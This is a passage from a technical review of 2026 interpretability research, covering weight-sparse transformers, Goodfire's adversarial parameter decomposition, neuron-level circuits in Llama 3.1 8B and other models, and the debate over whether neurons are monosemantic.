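These models are also trained to minimise cross-entropy, so training can still favour sharing neurons between features. Gao and colleagues report that circuits for the more complex tasks contain nodes that serve several functions, though this happens far less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that making models much wider would remove it. They also found that limiting activations too strictly worsened the trade-off between ability and interpretability, which fits Anthropic's experience.

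The claim that architecture cannot produce a fully monosemantic language model therefore still holds. But Bricken and colleagues also called the approach non-viable, which now looks too pessimistic, at least for small models and simple tasks. People can understand a circuit even if some of its nodes do other things elsewhere, as long as it has few enough connections to trace.

The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of OpenAI's Python models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in the dense ones.

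The main disadvantage of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. With the total size fixed, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the group had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect the method to produce a model that competes with the strongest dense ones.

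They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. Part of the loss penalized differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

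The researchers then edited an entry in the sparse model that stored the type of quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, whose probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to an entry that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both entries by hand, and a successful edit shows only that the bridge can translate this information between the two models, not that they compute it with the same circuit.

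### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Goodfire's method needs no special model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to an ordinary four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on text from the Pile. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

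Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which the group calls a subcomponent. Applied to a vector x, it gives (v · x)u, so it reads along v and writes along u. If v is (1, 0) and u is (2, 1), the input (3, 5) gives a reading of 3 and an output of (6, 3), and the second entry of the input has no effect. A transcoder feature also reads along one direction and writes along another, but the subcomponents and the remainder Δ have to add up to the model's real weights. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

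Infinitely many sums would give the same W, so the method needs a way to choose one. It assumes that a model uses only a small part of its weights on any one text. For instance, removing knowledge of French capitals should do no harm when the text is about cooking. A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by some number between g and 1, so a necessary subcomponent stays unchanged and a removable one can be anywhere from fully present to absent. It runs the model with these altered weights and measures the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence.

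Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the most damaging multipliers a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random multipliers |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens, where p is a positive constant |
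| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important at many tokens |
| Remainder | The size of Δ |

The frequency term prevents polysemantic subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms used at different tokens. Suppose two such mechanisms are each necessary at seven different tokens, with no overlap, and a single rank-one matrix could hold both. The importance term is 14 whether they are merged or separate. The frequency term multiplies each importance by log₂(1 + the number of tokens at which that subcomponent is important). The total is 7 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 42 if they are separate and 14 × 3.9, or about 55, if they are merged, so training separates them.

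### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

An easier test would switch off all the unimportant subcomponents together and check whether the predictions stay the same. A decomposition can pass this test and still have nothing to do with how the model works. For example, a decomposition could split a "matrix" that is just the number 1 into three copies of 1, one for each of three kinds of text, plus a leftover piece of −2. On each kind of text, one copy would count as important, and the other two copies and the −2 would count as removable.

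| Pieces left on | Sum | Same as the real weight? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The important copy only | 1 | Yes |
| All three copies and the leftover | 1 | Yes |
| All three copies, no leftover | 3 | No |
| The important copy and the leftover | −1 | No |

The model contains one mechanism rather than three, but only the last two rows show this. In the extreme case, a decomposition could invent a separate piece for every training text and reproduce all the model's answers as a lookup table would. VPD prevents this by requiring the predictions to hold under any combination of removals. If two subcomponents cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing one is not, VPD should count both as important.

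Thousands of subcomponents have too many combinations to test them all. Random multipliers take little compute to try, but they rarely hit the worst case. VPD therefore also uses the adversarial ablation in its name, which applies gradient ascent to change the multipliers step by step in whatever direction disturbs the predictions most.

Goodfire's researchers reached this design in stages. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025) introduced the idea of splitting a model's weights into parts, only a few of which the model uses on any given input. Each part was as large as the whole model, which took a great deal of memory, so stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025) used rank-one pieces instead and tested them with random ablations. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. Others have since used SPD to find the attention heads that continue repeated sequences in a toy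 transformer, and to decompose a single layer of GPT-2 Small. VPD added the adversarial search and the frequency term, and the group says its model is the first complete language model anyone has decomposed this way.

### Ten thousand subcomponents

The group allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 were ever important, and on average 205 were important at a given token. When the researchers kept only the important ones at each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With all the subcomponents kept and only Δ removed, the loss was 2.72. Together, the subcomponents therefore reproduce nearly all of the model, but the important ones alone leave out a good deal of what it learned.

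The decomposition also withstands only a limited search. After 20 steps of gradient ascent, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, compared with 67 for setting all the weight matrices to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because unused parts of a network still interfere slightly, and a long enough search can combine many small disturbances that would never otherwise occur together. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should cover the ablations someone might realistically want to perform.

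With each method's usual training, VPD lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active units. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders train on one layer's output at a time. The advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objectives, though VPD still did better when tested on an objective it had not been trained on. A language model rated the texts for VPD subcomponents about as coherent as those for ordinary transcoder features, once tokens where a subcomponent's importance was below 0.1 were excluded.

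VPD and transcoders differ most clearly in feature splitting. When the researchers increased VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The removal requirement explains VPD's steady count, because splitting one mechanism into several produces the wrong total whenever more than one of the pieces is on. The steady count means that the size of the map no longer depends on the capacity the researchers chose, though it does not prove that the count is correct.

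### Attention across several heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any others, which lets it address something that attribution graphs built from transcoders leave out, namely why a head reads from one token and not another. A head's attention score comes from a query at the token doing the reading and a key at the token being read. Once VPD has split the query and key matrices, the score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

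score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y)

Here x is the vector at the reading token, y is the vector at the token being read, and the middle factor depends on the head and on the distance between the tokens. If a query subcomponent reads 4 from x, a key subcomponent reads 3 from y, and the middle factor is 0.5, the pair adds 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 to the score.

In the second attention layer, one pair is important at nearly every token and raises attention to the token just before it. Interpretability researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head", and this model has one that puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. But the pair works in several heads at once. Ablating its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query subcomponents made hardly any difference.

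The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Different heads attend to these boundaries at different distances, which could help the model keep track of open brackets or lists.

Another query subcomponent responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its causal importance is usually high only when the verb follows "it" or "there", because only then is there a matching key to attend to. This query-key pair detects grammar imprecisely and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for the pair is mostly observational, with no ablation test like the one for the previous-token pair.

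### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

The researchers also used a subcomponent to edit the model by hand. In the third layer's MLP, they found several subcomponents that are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the write direction, u, of one of these subcomponents with the direction that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o".

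For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters to make the same change without disturbing other text. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the tokens near an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The manual edit does show that the subcomponent is active in the right places and that its effect is predictable enough to redirect. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* goes further and calls the edit a demonstration that VPD identifies real machinery inside models. That is generous, because LoRA made the same change without identifying anything, and the researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted almost entirely to them.

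### A six-part circuit that fails

Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs to trace complete answers, with subcomponents as the nodes. Each edge is a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one subcomponent directly influenced another on a given prompt. The graphs cannot reproduce the model's calculation by themselves.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the responsible subcomponents, the researchers trained new importance values for this one prediction, once with random and adversarial ablation and once with the easier test, in which each subcomponent is multiplied by its importance. The easier test left six subcomponents, and the stricter ablation test left 150.

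| Condition | Probability of "her" with 6 subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 150 subcomponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random ablation of the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial ablation of the rest | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Some of the six subcomponents carry "female" from "princess" to "lost" through attention, while the others detect the verb and promote pronouns. Together they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Both routes are among the strongest in the larger graph, and ablating one subcomponent on the "female" route in the full model changes its top answer to "his". This explanation is therefore accurate but incomplete. The six give "her" such a high probability partly because the easier test removed everything that promotes other words. In the full model, some subcomponents promote those words and others suppress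 them. A circuit that gives the answer a higher probability than the full model does is a sign that competing subcomponents like these have been removed.

A prompt about brackets shows how the easier test can mislead about whether a specific part matters. After "<u,v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's important output subcomponents at "v" from the full model cuts that to 0.015, so they clearly matter. When they are removed from the graph instead, the probability stays at almost exactly 1 under the easier test but falls to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, in line with the full model. Random ablation is not a reliable substitute either. A princess circuit found with it had 14 subcomponents, and its probability also fell below 0.0005 under the adversarial test.

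Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work on circuits, in which researchers search for a small set of parts that can do a task with the rest masked. The pruning of the weight-sparse models fits this description. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test, and they found it much harder to keep a circuit working when they replaced the nodes outside it with values from random training text. Their nested-list circuit has independent support because it predicted errors in the full model, but their other circuits could be missing parts, as the six-part princess circuit is.

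A stricter test also makes the result harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues followed the two main routes through the princess graph and did not try to explain the rest of its 150 subcomponents. Even that graph lost about a quarter of the probability of "her" after a search of only four steps.

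## Reading neurons directly again: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3

MLP neurons are part of the model itself, so a map made of neurons needs no second network, has no reconstruction error, and lists the same units every time. Researchers gave up these advantages because neurons seemed unreadable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the evidence behind that decision: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, automated explanations of them often fit badly, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. After SAEs did poorly in several control tests, a few groups re-examined how strong this evidence was.

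### Neurons that can add or subtract

Most of this newer work uses models such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose neurons are more complicated than the ones described at the start. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Here x is the token's vector, and σ(z) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as z increases. The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is well below zero, the neuron is almost off, whatever the other factor is. If the gate is open, u · x can make the activation positive or negative:

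| g · x | u · x | SiLU(g · x) | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 |

The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector, w, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so it adds a multiple of w in the first row and subtracts the same multiple in the second. Researchers call the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles and often describe them separately because they can have different effects.

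### Two hundred neurons for singular and plural

The subject–verb agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues needed far more components when built from neurons than from SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and two colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argue that much of the difference came from how the earlier study measured neurons.

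The earlier study used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Each active neuron changes nearly every coordinate of that vector, so its contribution is spread over thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning. Using activations instead of output coordinates made the Transluce team's agreement circuits for Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller, which left them only somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

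The team closed the rest of the gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's effect. Integrated gradients, the earlier method, can be noisy in deep models, and the team's version of it needed ten backward passes. They replaced it with a method called RelP, which needs one. RelP treats parts of the model as constants while it calculates gradients: the value of σ in each neuron, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the attention patterns. The model's output on the text stays the same, but the gradients are now those of a simpler, more nearly linear model. The score for a neuron is

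score = (activation on the sentence − activation on its counterpart) × gradient of m in the simplified model

where m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, and the counterpart is the same sentence with a singular subject made plural or the reverse.

Multiplication needs one more rule. In the first row of the table above, 5.28 is the product of a gate value of 1.76 and a second reading of 3. If σ is constant, multiplying each reading by its gradient credits both the gate's reading and the second reading with the full 5.28, so the total is twice what it should be. RelP halves both gradients, so each reading gets 2.64 and the two add up to 5.28.

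The researchers chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of the four sentence types. They then tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, running the original model rather than the simplified one. With about 200 neurons, the circuits were nearly perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb. Circuits built from Llama Scope's SAE features for the MLP outputs were no smaller. The neurons also did well when the team chose them without using the paired sentences, which matters because most text has no natural counterpart.

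This is strong evidence that the earlier comparison was unfair to neurons, but it doesn't show that people can read the circuits. Adding the connections between neurons makes the circuits much more complicated, and reaching 80% faithfulness took roughly 100,000 connections. The team ablated only neurons, so the attention layers kept running normally and the circuits don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. The ablations also replaced the neurons' activations with fixed values, which is an easier test than the adversarial ablation that broke the six-part princess circuit.

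### From Dallas to Austin in 23 neurons

The team then asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question that others had traced in Gemma 2 2B with transcoders. RelP found 257 neurons with a large enough effect on the answer. The researchers read automated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 with particularly meaningful ones, and sorted them into the same kinds of group that Anthropic had found in its own model:

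| Group | Neurons | Layers | One of the descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Primarily Houston |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | "Is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. This matches the result in Gemma, even though the model and the units were different, so the Texas step is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoders.

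However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, leaving out 234 others that also affected the answer. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Some of the descriptions they did use are also odd. For example, a neuron that helps the model say "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'", which doesn't suggest that role.

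They got a more surprising result from one neuron in layer 23, the most influential of the "say a capital" group. Across 50 such questions, they scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital. Huang and colleagues had never managed to change an answer in GPT-2 XL by swapping one neuron. The intervention was also far milder than the one in Gemma, where researchers multiplied some features by ten.

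### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap, who did their study in Anthropic's fellowship programme, interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of the same Llama model is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", the next word the model needs, though someone who looked only at the texts would probably call it polysemantic. Its automated description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

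A neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector. If that vector promoted both "John" and "copper", the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and later layers would have to deal with the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is much less mixing than the older studies suggest, but the test counts only mixed outputs, so a neuron that fires on two unrelated subjects passes if both need the same output. The test seems right for predicting how a neuron affects the answer, but not for deciding whether it can be used to detect discussions of the Gospels, because a neuron that promotes "John" would also fire on password crackers.

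They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If so, neurons in different layers can be compared by their outputs, without first working out how each layer represents information.

Facts were indeed spread out, since the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got one wrong. But these neurons were still readable, because they generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model recalled each fact through several paths that people could follow, and this redundancy makes facts hard to remove. The Dallas question in Gemma 2 had a similar structure, with one path through Texas and shortcuts directly to Austin.

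In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their outputs. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also done worse than trained classifiers, and unlike neurons, they require training an SAE first. As steering vectors, the neurons did about as well as trained methods. SAE features had steered badly on AxBench when researchers chose them by label alone, so considering outputs when choosing the neurons may account for some of the difference.

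### Every neuron of Qwen3-8B, one at a time

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that names no authors, steered Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with each of its 442,368 neurons in turn, asking it each time, "Who are you?" The model normally introduces itself as Qwen, but it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7 was increased.

For the library, every neuron was pushed both up and down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, and another 4% of replies were off-topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned these categories, and no human has checked them. Long pushes also made the replies unstable. When 580 clear personas were rerun with the prompts grouped differently for processing, 536 reappeared.

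The site describes this as pushing a neuron, which here meant adding the neuron's output direction to the residual stream, not setting the neuron to a value it takes on real text. The first push was 1.25 times as long as a typical stream vector at that layer. If the reply was incoherent, a shorter push was tried. Each reply took about 2.1 tries on average, so many of the first tries must have failed.

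The results show that one neuron's output direction can be enough to turn the whole reply towards a subject, but they provide little evidence about what the neuron contributes at its normal strength. The site also reports no control with random directions of the same length, and those directions might produce strange personas too.

### "Iy", "diy" and "do it yourself"

The return to neurons drew wide attention in October 2026, when Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published his essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis. His central idea is that most apparently polysemantic neurons began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things, which he calls recursive generalisation. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected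 two unrelated things.

In superposition as Cammarata describes it, a network that had run out of neurons would give a neuron whatever new function interfered least with its existing one, so the two could be unrelated. Recursive generalisation instead predicts that each new function will be close to something the neuron already does. Researchers can test this prediction by saving copies of a model during training and tracking a neuron across them. Cammarata says it has held wherever he has looked.

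Cammarata's account also differs from the toy model that Bricken and colleagues used, in which a neuron covers two unrelated features because doing so lowers the loss. Both accounts allow mixed neurons without superposition, but only Cammarata's implies that the features a neuron mixes should be related.

Part of his case concerns InceptionV1, an older image model that contains the field's best-known polysemantic neuron, which is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires on foxes' faces and pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases help because people can invent a link between almost any two things after seeing them, but it is harder to make up an explanation that also predicts which images won't activate the neuron.

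For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which is well above the size range considered here. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation still counts. One neuron, for instance, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including the weak activations makes its function broader but not arbitrary.

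### 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons he had helped to explain in 2023. In a random sample of 500, he now reckons that about 70% have just one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports. The 2023 figure was 1.7%. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the jump from 1.7% to the essay's 90% does not compare like with like, and the same is true of the two figures for GPT-2 XL:

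| | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | All 307,200 | 500 chosen at random |
| Reader | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with current AI tools |
| Question | Did the explanation do well enough on a numerical measure? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% |

The sample of 500 random neurons is large enough that chance would move the result by only about four percentage points either way.

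The change of question matters much more. OpenAI had scored how well GPT-4 could predict activations from an explanation, so a neuron with a single clear meaning could fail if GPT-4 missed the pattern. In 2026, a neuron could count as having one main meaning even if no short phrase predicts its activations accurately. The 2023 figure, about 5,200 neurons, was the project's most generous measure and is several times the number whose explanations scored 0.8 or more.

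The new reading suggests that the old scores badly understated how much sense GPT-2 XL's neurons make, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from a looser standard. Running the new descriptions through the 2023 test, with a current model as the simulator, would separate the two. The difference between 70% in GPT-2 XL and 90% in Qwen3-32B also doesn't show that larger models have cleaner neurons, because the Qwen figure counts each pole separately, whereas GPT-2's neurons have no gates and their activations hardly go below zero.

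### Can a description predict a neuron?

Goodfire's companion paper the following month put neuron descriptions through more demanding tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is again much larger than the models on these maps, but the same tests would work on a small one. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and a judge model then used the description in three ways:

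- It decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activation at each token where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these predictions back into the model repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

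The detection test is the easiest to pass. A neuron described as "Colorado" will rarely fire on a random passage, so even a rough description is enough to distinguish random passages from those that activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues had found the faults in GPT-4's explanations by using sentences that fitted the explanations. The writing test is closer to their method, because it uses new text written from the description. However, it can't show what else makes the neuron fire. For example, one Colorado neuron in the paper occasionally fires for tornadoes too.

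Tigges and colleagues also looked at each neuron's inputs and at what uses its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The neuron that adds "John" has one meaning if the shared name is enough, but two if a hacking tool and an apostle called John count as separate meanings.

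Better labels would not address his other concern, that people may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless by itself but forms part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but the princess circuit had a milder version of the same problem, because its six parts were correctly described but most of the relevant parts were missing.

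### Fourteen thousand neurons for one token

Even perfectly labelled neurons may be too numerous to read. The companion paper had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could lose the weakest 92.2% of the activations it tested with only a 2.9% rise in loss. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each token. The method keeps the most active neurons in each layer and sets the others to zero. In every family of ordinary, dense models, the number rose with size:

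| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model has to keep falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs at each token is still about 20 times as large.

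These counts are consistent with the 200 neurons that handled agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. An agreement circuit has to preserve only the difference between two verb forms, with everything outside it held at an average. Here the model must keep predicting all kinds of text almost as well as before with the other neurons set to zero, which is harsher than averaging. The method also selects neurons by how strongly they are active rather than by how much they affect the prediction, so a better selection method might need fewer. The figure of 14,000 is therefore an upper estimate of what the smallest Gemma needs, but the true number is probably still too large for a full account of one token to be readable.

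inneratom-ai also question how clean the companion paper's model is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One more expert processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched in the ablations. Once its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all of the neurons together brings this down to 12%.

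A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are by sending similar tokens to the same expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. The group haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also haven't tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main function, although they plan to.

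### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron in GPT-2 XL, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition in terms of the number of dimensions available, so it can be present in the stream even if it is absent from the neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, enough for 6,400 features to have one each. But these neurons all write into a stream with only 1,600 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, and the neurons in all 48 layers write into the same stream.

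How much this matters depends on how many neurons are active. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.025. If a later neuron reads along the output direction of one earlier neuron while 10 others are equally active, the interference is usually about 8% of the signal. With 1,000 others, it is about 80%. A later neuron's gate can block a little interference by staying closed until the signal is large, but not interference as large as 80% of the signal.

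Training has presumably arranged real output vectors to interfere less than random ones would. Many neurons may also write the same thing to the residual stream. If an output means roughly the same in most layers, as Shone and Dunlap found, neurons in different layers can add to a shared direction, and the stream holds fewer distinct features than there are neurons, though how many fewer is unknown.

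Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and a list of neurons leaves out the information these heads move from one token to another. Even with a readable set of neurons, we would still need methods that describe the stream. The two can be used together. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer and also steered the model's answers by rotating circular representations in the residual stream.
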